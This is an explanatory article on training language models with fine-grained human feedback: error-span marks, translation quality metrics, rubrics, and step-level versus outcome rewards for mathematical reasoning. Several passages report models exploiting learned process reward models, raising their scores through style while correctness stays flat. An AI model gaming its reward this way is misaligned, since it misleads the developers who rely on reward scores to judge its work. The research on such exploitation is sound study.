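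Marking errors took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, the same as collecting preferences. However, annotators giving preferences compared four responses to each question, which produced six pairs. Those marking errors read only one response, although they also wrote a corrected version of it. Marking errors therefore cost about four times as much per response.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error and combined the three scores:

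reward = 0.3 × (sum of clause scores) + 0.5 × (sum of sentence scores) + 0.3 × completeness

A clause or sentence scores +1 if the reward model finds no error in it and −1 if it finds one. Completeness is a single score for the whole response. The team also subtracted the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The language model receives each reward at the end of the clause or sentence that earned it, which does some of the work of credit assignment. (Step labels do something similar for the steps of a mathematical solution.)

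This is the sum rule again. If each part of the rice responses is a sentence with one clause, A scores 4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.2 and B scores 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.6. These totals leave out completeness, which would probably help A further. A true, relevant sentence adds 0.8, while a false but relevant one subtracts only 0.2, so one true sentence offsets four false ones. A false sentence with two relevant clauses adds 0.1. The formula also doesn't account for severity, so the ten-day claim lowers the score no more than a trivial error would.

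In practice, training on these rewards did reduce factual errors. Training on ordinary preference labels reduced them too, but it made the model produce more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than before. The reward models' own scores show roughly how large the changes were:

| Training | Sentences scored as factual | Clauses scored as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.9% | 51.3% |
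| Preference labels | 78.1% | 48.2% |
| Error marks | 81.6% | 51.3% |

These scores favour the model trained on error marks, because the same reward models guided its training. But human annotators who marked errors in the responses to 200 test questions also found fewer errors of each type in its responses than in those of the preference-trained model.

The result was less clear when annotators compared the two models' responses as a whole. They preferred the model trained on error marks for 61 questions (30.5 per cent) and the other model for 49 (24.5 per cent), and called the rest ties. A gap this small could easily be due to chance.

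The completeness reward model picked the more complete response in 70.9 per cent of pairs, while a reward model trained on overall preferences predicted only 57.2 per cent of people's choices. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that overall judgements are more ambiguous. But the two models were tested on different kinds of label. The completeness labels came from the annotators' marks, so the response with less missing information always counted as the better one. The gap shows that completeness was easier to predict than overall preference, but not that the completeness model was a better guide to what people want.

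A separate experiment on toxic language gives clearer evidence that the location of a reward matters. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older language model, using an automatic detector to score the toxicity of its text. One version gave a single reward for the whole text, and another rewarded or penalised each sentence by how much it changed the toxicity score. Average toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Both versions used the same detector, so the larger drop did not come from a better detector, although the team tuned each version's settings separately.

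Error marks also let a developer change how much weight each quality gets after annotation. Wu and colleagues chose weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 by trying different values until all three scores rose during training. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made responses 46 per cent longer on average. The share of sentences scored as factual rose from 76 to 86 per cent, but the share of clauses scored as relevant fell from 64 to about 43 per cent. When the team removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it gave short, direct answers that were often made up. Preference labels already reflect how the annotators weighed the qualities, so a developer who wants different weights may need new labels.

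### Liked and disliked passages

Wu and colleagues asked annotators only about errors. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues also asked what annotators liked. Four annotators read pairs of long responses that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote from documents such as restaurant reviews and research papers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better response.

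The dataset covers 277 responses, which average 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones each. The passages average about 79 words each.

The four annotators agreed moderately on which response was better in the 100 items they all annotated (kappa of 0.47), but hardly at all on exact passages or reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the low agreement on passages and reasons isn't real disagreement, because nobody had to mark every good and bad passage, so two annotators who highlight different faults may both be right. The team expects that annotators would often have accepted one another's marks, but didn't ask them. If the team is right, an unmarked passage isn't necessarily good.

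Annotating a pair this way took 455 seconds, 9 per cent longer than the 419 seconds for a simple choice. Annotators presumably spent most of that time reading two long responses and the source document, which a careful annotator has to do in either case.

The team then gave the marks to the model that had written the responses, which rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from start to end. Each new version became the winner in a pair with the version before it. For response A, the first rewrite might replace "ten days" with "one day" and leave everything else alone. If the rewrite succeeds, the new version is better in one respect and equal in all others, so choosing between them requires no combining rule. The pair therefore gives no information about how much good advice would outweigh an error.

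CH-Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model on several kinds of pair. Four people made 263 comparisons of the resulting models' responses to 40 new prompts, and an AI judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The results are Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a bigger gap means a higher expected share of wins:

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Gap to the best model, 95% interval | Elo, AI judge |
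|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Finished rewrites, to imitate | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and finished rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Successive edits, 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Successive edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | (best) | 1629 |

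A gap of 169 points means the best model should beat the one trained on ordinary preferences 73 per cent of the time, but the interval is wide and the true figure could be anywhere from 51 to 81 per cent. The AI judge's results have a narrower interval and are clearer evidence for the rewrites. Neither set of judges found a reliable difference between successive edits and finished rewrites, so splitting the changes into single steps may add little.

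It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the human marks. The rewriting model might have improved its responses without being told which passages people disliked, and CH-Wang and colleagues did not test this. Training on the finished rewrites alone brought no improvement, so the contrast between the old and new versions must have mattered. But the contrast could work just as well if the model chose the passages itself. A fair test would compare these results with those from rewrites made without marks and rewrites made with randomly placed marks. The team lists AI-supplied marks as future work and also asks whether the reasons are necessary.

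The comparison with ordinary preferences is also complicated because the models trained on edits had first learned to imitate the finished rewrites and used a different loss. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses for each kind of data and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. Standard DPO was best only for ordinary preference pairs. On successive edits, it could make the model's output degenerate badly, which is a known risk when the two responses in a pair are nearly identical.

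### Errors in translation

Translators have a more established system for marking errors, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for machine translation at Google. Professional translators highlight each error in a segment of one or more sentences, and give it a category and a severity. The marks then become points, with fewer being better:

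| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major: may confuse or mislead the reader | 5 |
| Minor: noticeable, but the meaning survives | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| Segment too garbled to mark | 25 |

Annotators mark at most five errors in each segment, so the worst possible total is 25. According to the guidelines, annotation costs about $1 per segment with three annotators.

This system gives no credit for merits. On the rice question, A would get 5 penalty points for the ten-day claim and B would get none, however many good tips A contained. This approach makes more sense for translation, because every translation of a text should have the same content, so a good one gets nothing wrong and leaves nothing out.

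Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of minor errors at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems. They did not base it on how much harm a major error does to readers. They also dropped a "critical" severity, which the original standard suggests weighting at 100, because what counts as critical depends on the use. The ten-day claim, for example, might well count as critical in food safety.

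They applied the system to translations from a 2020 competition, which had already ranked them by overall ratings. The new rankings were very different. For English to German, one human translation had come last out of ten by overall ratings, perhaps because its translators had deliberately avoided literal wording. It came third under MQM, behind two other human translations. For Chinese to English, the two rankings were negatively correlated.

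Freitag and colleagues also asked other professional translators for a simple overall rating from 0 to 6. These ratings ranked the systems mostly as MQM did and also put the human translations first, so much of the difference between the MQM and competition results came from who did the rating rather than from marking errors. For Chinese to English, the competition had used crowdworkers, who compared each translation with a human one without referring to the Chinese original. On individual segments, the professionals' overall ratings and MQM totals agreed less well, with a correlation of about 0.5.

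### Marks and overall scores together

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked translators and bilingual speakers to mark major and minor errors without categorizing them, and then to score the segment from 0 to 100. A typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM.

This format allows a direct comparison between the annotator's own overall score and a score computed from the same errors by subtracting 5 for each major error and 1 for each minor one. Kocmi and colleagues judged both against a separate, high-quality set of MQM scores for 13 English-to-German translation systems. The annotators' own scores ranked the systems more accurately. They also correlated better with the MQM scores on individual segments, at 0.23 and 0.25 in two groups of annotators, against 0.17 and 0.24 for the formula. This is surprising because the MQM scores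 were themselves weighted sums of errors, which should have helped the formula.

One reason may be that annotators take account of errors they don't mark. To check whether annotators were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. Annotators marked the random words in only 56 per cent of cases, but in 86 per cent they scored the damaged translation lower than the original. An overall score can therefore contain information that the marks lack, although it doesn't show how the annotator arrived at it.

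The formula also penalises length. If a text with two major errors is repeated in full, its score falls from −10 to −20, although the quality hasn't changed. Wu and colleagues' reward has the opposite problem. It can rise as a response gets longer because error-free sentences earn points. Dividing by length would fix both problems, but it would replace the sum rule with an average, which a minor but useful tip can lower.

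### How many errors annotators miss

Even professionals mark errors inconsistently. When Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM annotators to repeat their work after two months, only 29 per cent of marks overlapped with a mark from the other session, and about 12 per cent overlapped with one of the same category and severity.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, found that the main problem is missed errors. When professional translators reviewed their own earlier marks, they kept more than 80 per cent unchanged and deleted about 10 per cent. They also added new marks equal to 30 per cent of the original number for Chinese to English, and 41 per cent for English to German. When they reviewed another person's marks, they added new marks equal to more than half the original number.

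Annotators also agreed more with each other after a second look, which suggests that most of the errors they added were real. But reviewers can trust existing marks too much. Riley and colleagues added false marks to text that nobody had criticised, and reviewers left 13 per cent of them unchanged in one language pair and 25 per cent in the other, with one reviewer keeping 79 per cent.

The most recent figures come from an Apple study, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026). It measured agreement with F1, which is 1 when two people mark the same errors and 0 when their marks never overlap. Even when a single shared character counted as a match, human annotators reached only 0.51 on one MQM dataset. F1 was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Agreement on the translation scores calculated from these marks was also mostly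 below the usual threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions, although Almaghout and colleagues question whether that threshold is realistic for such a difficult task.

Four language models generally agreed with human annotators less than the annotators agreed with one another about where the errors were. Most of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators gave these zero, but the models systematically gave them high scores for accuracy, despite an instruction to give zero to a translation in the wrong variety. Almaghout and colleagues ran two of the four models with reasoning switched off and a third with little reasoning, and newer models may do better.

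### Training on marked translations

Noisy marks can still be useful for training. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, were the first to train a translation model directly on MQM marks. (This is a different Zhang from the lead author of *Diverging Preferences*.) Their method, Training with Annotations, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025, treats three kinds of text differently:

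- marked error: loss = −w × log(1 − p)
- text before the first error: loss = −log p
- unmarked text after the first error: no loss

Here p is the probability the model gives the stretch of text, and w is 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. If the model gives a major error a probability of one half, the loss is 3.5. At a probability of 1 per cent, the loss is only 0.05, so training does little to lower the probability further.

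The loss applies to the marked stretch as a whole because not every piece of it is a mistake. In one example, a translation says "a blessing in disguise" where it should say "a blessing in adversity". The model writes "disguise" in two pieces, "dis" and "guise". The mistake is "dis", and "guise" is the sensible way to continue after it. Training on the whole stretch can make "dis" less likely without making "guise" less likely to follow it.

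Text after an error gets no loss because the model should no longer write the words that lead up to that text, so the order of the parts matters. The model would learn from all three good tips in response A because the ten-day claim comes last, but from none of them if the claim came first.

Zhang and colleagues started with a translation model of about 600 million parameters and trained it on roughly 30,000 marked translations for each language pair. For comparison, they trained it with DPO on pairs ranked by total error points. Both methods used the same marks, but DPO received only which translation had the better total. The table shows each model's error according to MetricX, an automatic scorer on which lower is better:

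| Training | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| Imitating all the translations | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| DPO on total error points | 3.79 | 4.07 |
| Training with Annotations | 2.94 | 4.09 |

Training on the locations of errors clearly helped for English to German. For Chinese to English, DPO and Training with Annotations were statistically tied on MetricX, but Training with Annotations scored much higher on a second scorer, COMET. The evaluation used only automatic scorers, and MetricX had been trained on marks on the same translations.

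For English to German, leaving the marked errors out of training lowered the score (lower is better) from 3.57 to 3.49, and penalising them lowered it to 3.33. Most of the gain came from ignoring everything after the first error, which lowered the score to 2.94. That step made no difference for Chinese to English, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why.

When the team added human translations to the data, Training with Annotations scored 2.88 for English to German. A simpler method, which imitated only the human translations and other translations with no marked errors, came close at 2.95. It requires knowing whether a translation contains an error, but not where. It works less well if almost every response has a fault, as in CH-Wang and colleagues' data, because little would be left to imitate.

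### Rubrics with points

A rubric sets out what a good response should contain before anyone judges one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposes using the resulting scores to train models. HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well models handle conversations about health, uses rubrics for evaluation. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring. Physicians write criteria for each conversation and give each one between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. A language model then decides whether the response meets each criterion, yes or no. The score for a conversation is

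score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

A response with serious faults can score below zero. The final result is the average over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

An invented rubric for the rice question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the rice quickly | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Says to refrigerate it | +6 | 6 | 6 |
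| Says to reheat it until steaming | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives a safe storage time | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives a dangerous storage time | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| Total out of 20 | | 6 | 11 |

B wins, 0.55 to 0.30. If the penalty for the dangerous storage time were 3 points instead of 9, A would win with 0.60. The table shows how much each good or bad part counts, so a food-safety expert could object to the weights, which nobody can do with a preference label.

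The format still limits what a rubric can express. Each criterion counts separately and no fault can subtract more than 10 points, so two merits worth 10 points each outweigh the worst single error. A physician who thinks that one dangerous claim should make a response fail, as under the worst-part rule, can't express that with one criterion. Yes-or-no judgements also lose detail. A response that gives a storage time of five days would lose the same 9 points as one that gives fifty.

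Writing the criteria takes the most work, because each conversation needs its own. Once they exist, a model can score any number of new responses against them, whereas span labels apply only to the responses annotators have read. But rubric scores don't reflect a fault that the rubric's writers didn't foresee, unless a general criterion happens to cover it.

### Omissions and weights

Response B's main fault is that it doesn't say how to cool the rice, so an annotator has no text to highlight. Each project handles omissions differently. Wu and colleagues judged completeness for the whole response and had annotators mark the sentences it should have used from the Wikipedia passages. Freitag and colleagues' translators highlighted the missing content in the original text, while Kocmi and colleagues provided a special tag for omissions. CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators give "It lacks depth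 or useful detail" as a reason for disliking a passage, which attaches the omission to whatever text is nearby.

Annotators find it hard to agree on omissions, even in translation, where the original text shows what should be there. Almaghout and colleagues report an F1 of 0.36 for omissions in their MQM data, and 0.20 in data from *Error Span Annotation*. The rice question has no original text, so annotators would also have to agree on what a complete answer contains. A rubric settles this in advance, but someone has to decide which omissions matter.

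Someone also has to choose the weights, which can decide the winner of a mixed pair but don't matter for one-sided pairs, such as the 42 per cent of HUMAINE votes that were sweeps. Wu and colleagues chose theirs to balance three scores during training, and Freitag and colleagues chose theirs to produce stable rankings. In HealthBench, the points reflect physicians' judgement. None of these weights came from asking the people who will use the responses how many good tips would make up for one dangerous error.

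Kocmi and colleagues asked annotators for an overall score as well as marks. This avoids choosing weights in advance, but again leaves unknown how annotators combine the parts into a score. Because the data include both the marks and the score, researchers with enough responses from each annotator could estimate that person's weights and test whether adding up the parts or going by the worst one fits the scores better. Errors that annotators missed would distort the result.

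## Labels for each step of a solution

The wrong storage time in response A doesn't make its tip about cooling rice worse. A mathematical solution is different, because each step usually builds on the ones before it. One wrong step can make the answer wrong even if the rest are good, though a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer if a later mistake cancels it. Developers can train a model on judgements of the final answer only, which is called outcome supervision, or on judgements of the individual steps, which is called process supervision.

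### Three solutions to one problem

Suppose a canteen spends $24 on six bags of rice, each weighing 2 kilograms, and cooks three-quarters of it. Each kilogram makes 8 portions, and every portion sells for $2. The question is how much profit the canteen makes. Here are three invented solutions:

| Step | Sound solution | One slip | Two slips that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rice bought | 6 × 2 = 12 kg | 6 × 2 = 12 kg | 6 × 2 = 12 kg |
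| 2. Rice cooked | ¾ × 12 = 9 kg | ¾ × 12 = 9 kg | ¾ × 12 = 8 kg |
| 3. Portions | 9 × 8 = 72 | 9 × 8 = 63 | 8 × 9 = 72 |
| 4. Sales | 72 × 2 = $144 | 63 × 2 = $126 | 72 × 2 = $144 |
| 5. Profit | 144 − 24 = $120 | 126 − 24 = $102 | 144 − 24 = $120 |
| Outcome label | Right | Wrong | Right |
| First wrong step | None | 3 | 2 |

Under outcome supervision, the developer only compares each answer with $120. A common way to train a reward model is then to give every step the same label as the answer. The model learns from the solution with one slip that steps 1 and 2 are wrong, although both are right, and from the solution with two slips that all five steps are right. More data will reduce the first mistake, because steps 1 and 2 also appear in many solutions with right answers, but it won't correct the second, because solutions whose slips cancel always count as right.

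Under process supervision, an annotator checks each step, but it can be unclear how to label a step that builds on an earlier mistake. Step 4 of the solution with one slip, for example, doubles 63 correctly, but 63 is the wrong number to double. Most datasets avoid this problem by recording only where the first error occurs. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators for the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. They labelled every step before it correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect.

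This rule gives no credit for recovering from a mistake. If the solution with one slip went on to say that 9 × 8 is really 72, Uesato and colleagues would still label the correction as wrong. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, allows a step that corrects an earlier mistake to count as good.

### The founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a right answer contained a wrong step. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The team then took the most common answer or used a reward model to help choose:

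| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

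The first two rows support the paper's best-known finding, that training on answers alone gives about as many right answers but more faulty reasoning. The evidence on reasoning is noisy, since the error ranges overlap. The lower end of each range counts only errors that both annotators marked, and the upper end counts errors that either marked. "Process" in this comparison means imitating whole solutions that people wrote rather than learning from step labels.

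The last two rows are a more direct test of step labels and show little difference. That may be because the step labels covered only 1,560 solutions, and the reward model trained on them started as a copy of the one trained on outcomes. But the outcome-trained reward model had also learned something about steps. Its predictions matched the step labels 85 per cent of the time, but the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer.

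They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. But one of their models, trained only on answers, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the correct number of face masks.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on solutions to competition problems. Annotators marked each step as good, bad or neutral and stopped at the first bad one. Because they stopped there, step labels add nothing to an outcome label when a solution is fully correct, and add only the location of the first mistake when it is wrong. The team mostly showed annotators solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because the model had the most to learn from them.

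A model trained on step labels is called a process reward model. Lightman and colleagues' model gave each step a probability of being correct, and they scored a solution by multiplying these together:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅

Suppose the sound solution's steps get probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, which multiply to 0.86. If the third step gets 0.05 instead, the product falls to 0.05, while the average falls only from 0.97 to 0.79. The worst-part rule, which takes the lowest step probability, gives a similar result here, and Lightman and colleagues found that it worked nearly as well as the product.

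The product and minimum rules differ more on long solutions. A solution with twenty steps at 0.97 each has a product of 0.54. A five-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.6 and four at 0.99 has a product of 0.58, so it wins under the product rule but loses under the minimum rule, 0.6 to 0.97.

To test the reward model, the team generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and picked the highest-scoring solution to each, a method called best-of-N. The chosen answer was right 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer.

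The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both, with the large process reward model labeling them in place of human annotators. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. They did better even than outcome labels that marked a solution wrong if its reasoning was faulty, so the advantage came partly from showing where a solution failed, not only from catching correct answers reached by bad reasoning.

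This is good evidence that step labels help a reward model choose between finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward model's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. That would be a harder test, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Labels estimated from continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd (2023) replaced the annotators with repeated attempts to finish the solution. Starting from a given step, a language model writes several continuations, and

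estimate for the step = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

A developer who has only the final answer to each problem can still label the steps of a solution, by having a model continue from each step several times and measuring the percentage of continuations that reach the correct answer. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains a reward model to predict this percentage, whereas human labels are 0 or 1. In a simpler version, a step counts as correct if any continuation succeeds. *MM-PRM* (2025) applies the same general approach to math problems with images.

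The estimate measures how well a particular model can finish from that point, not whether the step is correct. Suppose the model continues eight times from "9 × 8 = 63" and corrects the mistake in two of them. The wrong step gets an estimate of 25 per cent, and the simpler version labels it correct. On a hard problem, a correct step can get an estimate of zero because the model never solves the rest.

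Zhenru Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba examined these faults in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* (2025). They found that reward models trained on continuation estimates were worse at locating errors than those trained on human labels or on a strong language model's judgements. Best-of-N tests had partly hidden the problem because the models writing the solutions often reached right answers by faulty reasoning, and a reward model that failed to penalize such reasoning could still pick right answers. Several process reward models also tended to give their lowest score to the final step, which suggests that they were scoring the answer rather than the steps.

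ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step or report that there is none, shows the difference. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, list results for two reward models built on the same model with 7 billion parameters. The scores are F1, which here combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions:

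| Source of labels | School problems (GSM8K) | Hardest problems (Omni-MATH) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The two datasets differ in their solutions as well as their labels, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is much wider on the hardest problems than on the school ones, and a model's success at finishing a hard problem is least likely to show whether a step was correct. Zhang and colleagues responded by keeping only the solutions for which continuation estimates and a language model's judgement agreed on where the error was.

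Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, identify another problem, which arises when developers use the estimates directly as rewards. Suppose that, in the solution with one slip, the chance of finishing correctly is 50 per cent at the start and then 60, 80, 10, 0 and 0 per cent after the five steps. The wrong third step would receive a positive reward of 0.1, and a model could receive another 0.8 by restating step 2. Jia and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind can lead to worse behaviour, while rewarding the change in expected success is safe. The changes here are +0.1, +0.2, −0.7, −0.1 and 0. Step 3 gets the largest penalty, and a restatement gets no reward.

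### What outcomes can reveal about steps

Continuation estimates require extra attempts from the middle of a solution. Credit assignment is harder for a learner that has only finished solutions and their results, and theorists have reached conclusions about this problem that seem to conflict.

Jia and colleagues prove that outcome labels are not much worse than step labels, statistically speaking. Their learner looks for step rewards whose sum matches each solution's total, then uses them to judge new behaviour. The error in the estimated value of that behaviour is at most roughly

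H^1.5 × √( C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / number of solutions )

where H is the number of steps. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new behaviour takes a given action in a given state and how often the data contain it. Under this bound, doubling the number of steps multiplies the solutions needed by eight if C stays the same, which is costly but manageable.

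A learner's errors about individual steps can cancel in a sum. It could overrate step 2, underrate step 3 and still get every total right. Solutions that share intermediate states limit this cancellation. Suppose many solutions reach "9 kg cooked" by different routes and continue from there in different ways. If the learner's errors varied between routes, its totals would be wrong for at least some continuations.

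Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a lower bound that points the other way. In this model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad early step. If a fraction η of the difference survives each step, the number of outcomes needed to tell whether step t was good is at least

(1 − ε)² / ( η^(H − t) × Δ² )

Here Δ² is the size of the difference just after step t, and ε is the tolerated error rate. With η at 0.7, the bound for the first step is about 4 times the bound for the last step in a five-step solution, and about 39 million times in a fifty-step solution. If Δ² is 0.1, a million outcomes would be enough to judge steps up to about 32 steps from the end, or about 110 steps if η is raised to 0.9.

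The two results rest on different assumptions:

| | Jia and colleagues | Emadi |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | The sum of the step rewards | Right or wrong, depending on the last state |
| Coverage | Limited by assumption | Worsens exponentially with length |
| Evidence used | Intermediate states and totals | Final outcomes |
| Aim | Behaviour with a high total reward | Telling whether a particular step was good |

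Coverage is the main weakness of Jia and colleagues' result for language models. A language model writes one word at a time, and its state is everything it has written so far. Two solutions that reach "9 kg cooked" in different words are therefore in different states. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage then depends on whole solutions, which can make C grow exponentially with length. Their bound becomes useful again if the learner can recognise that differently worded solutions have reached the same point. They also extend the result to preference labels with Bradley-Terry noise, but that bound has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of total rewards.

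Emadi's bound is weaker than it first appears for a learner that can recognise intermediate states, because that learner could study each link in the chain separately instead of relying on the faint signal that reaches the end.

The difference in aims matters at least as much. Early steps can be hard to judge because later steps often repair them. A bad early step then hardly affects the answer, so a model can get answers right without anyone knowing which early steps were good, and the two theorems are compatible. Uesato and colleagues' results look like this, with similar answers but different reasoning. Early steps can also be hard to judge because later steps usually fail. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time and any error makes the answer wrong, a solution with 49 steps left succeeds only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The first step then matters a great deal, but its effect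 is hard to detect because successes are so rare.

Outcome labels can require far more attempts than step labels, even in short problems. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step task in which the number of attempts needed with outcome labels grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With feedback on each step, it grows only with the square of that number. The learner in this task has to find informative attempts for itself, whereas *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia and colleagues) assumed a dataset that already contained them.

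Emadi suggests that developers could label only some steps. A single check halfway through the fifty-step solution would cut the multiple for the first step from 39 million to about 5,000. If every step blurs the signal equally, a fixed number of checks work best when they are evenly spaced.

Emadi also argues that extra continuations soon stop helping. If the results of continuations from the same point have a correlation of 0.2, even 500 of them give only as much information as five independent ones. This limit applies when the continuations share some source of randomness. Continuations that a model samples independently from the same step don't have this correlation, because the errors they share come from the step itself, and the estimate should reflect those errors. More continuations would then give a more precise estimate, but still only of whether the model can finish the solution.

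### Step rewards in practice

The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped step rewards when it developed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels did not scale. The researchers also found that a model trained against a learned process reward model eventually exploited it. They still considered such reward models useful for choosing between solutions, but not worth the extra computation in training. R1's success made outcome rewards the common approach.

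Outcome rewards can fail to teach a model anything from hard problems. R1's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all of them are wrong, they get the same reward and none is reinforced. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got every sampled solution wrong on 46 per cent of problems in one training set and 83 per cent in a harder one.

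Their method uses step scores only for those problems. If some solutions in a group are right and others wrong, an automatic check of the answer determines the reward. If all are wrong, the method credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, compared with the group average. They report that this improved average accuracy on six tests by about 20 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model.

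Agrawal and colleagues avoid using the product or minimum of the step scores as a reward, because one mistaken step score could distort the reward for a whole solution and the model can raise its reward by imitating whatever style the reward model scores highly. In their tests, reward model scores rose while correctness stayed flat. They prove that adding a constant to all of the summed credits doesn't affect their own method. But a style that raises every individual step score by the same amount would add more to the summed credits for early steps, which have more steps after them, so the proof doesn't rule out this kind of gaming.

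Other researchers have looked for cheaper or more reliable labels. Fan and colleagues trained a model to judge solutions by writing out its reasoning, a label for each step and a verdict on the answer, but rewarded it only when the verdict was correct. Checking the steps should help the model reach the right verdict, so rewarding correct verdicts should also improve the checking. After training on 3,200 solutions labelled only right or wrong, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. The model trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, but the newer model was already better before this training. In a fairer comparison, where both methods started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, this method scored 77.7 and one based on continuations scored 61.7.

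Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, did without labels altogether. They put a plus sign after each step that might be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then measured how probable a language model found those signs. For an error at step 3, the score is

log P(+ after step 1) + log P(+ after step 2) + log P(− after step 3)

One method uses a language model to score several solutions together, with the earlier ones serving as examples for the later ones, and trains a reward model to find the most plausible position of the first error in each. This reward model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding first errors than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. Models trained with it exploited it less often than they exploited a reward model trained on real step labels, but they still did so sometimes.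 The method relies on the language model's existing ability to recognize errors, so it probably can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

*LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps in proofs written in ordinary language using Lean, a computer program that formally checks proofs. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds faulty solutions with a known first error, so nobody has to find it afterwards. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) scores steps less directly, by how confidently a mixture-of-experts model selects the few sub-networks that process each piece of text.

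More detailed rewards don't guarantee better reasoning. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with only half a billion parameters on GSM8K. Their step reward was the share of steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution:

| Reward | Right answers | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – |
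| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | – |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

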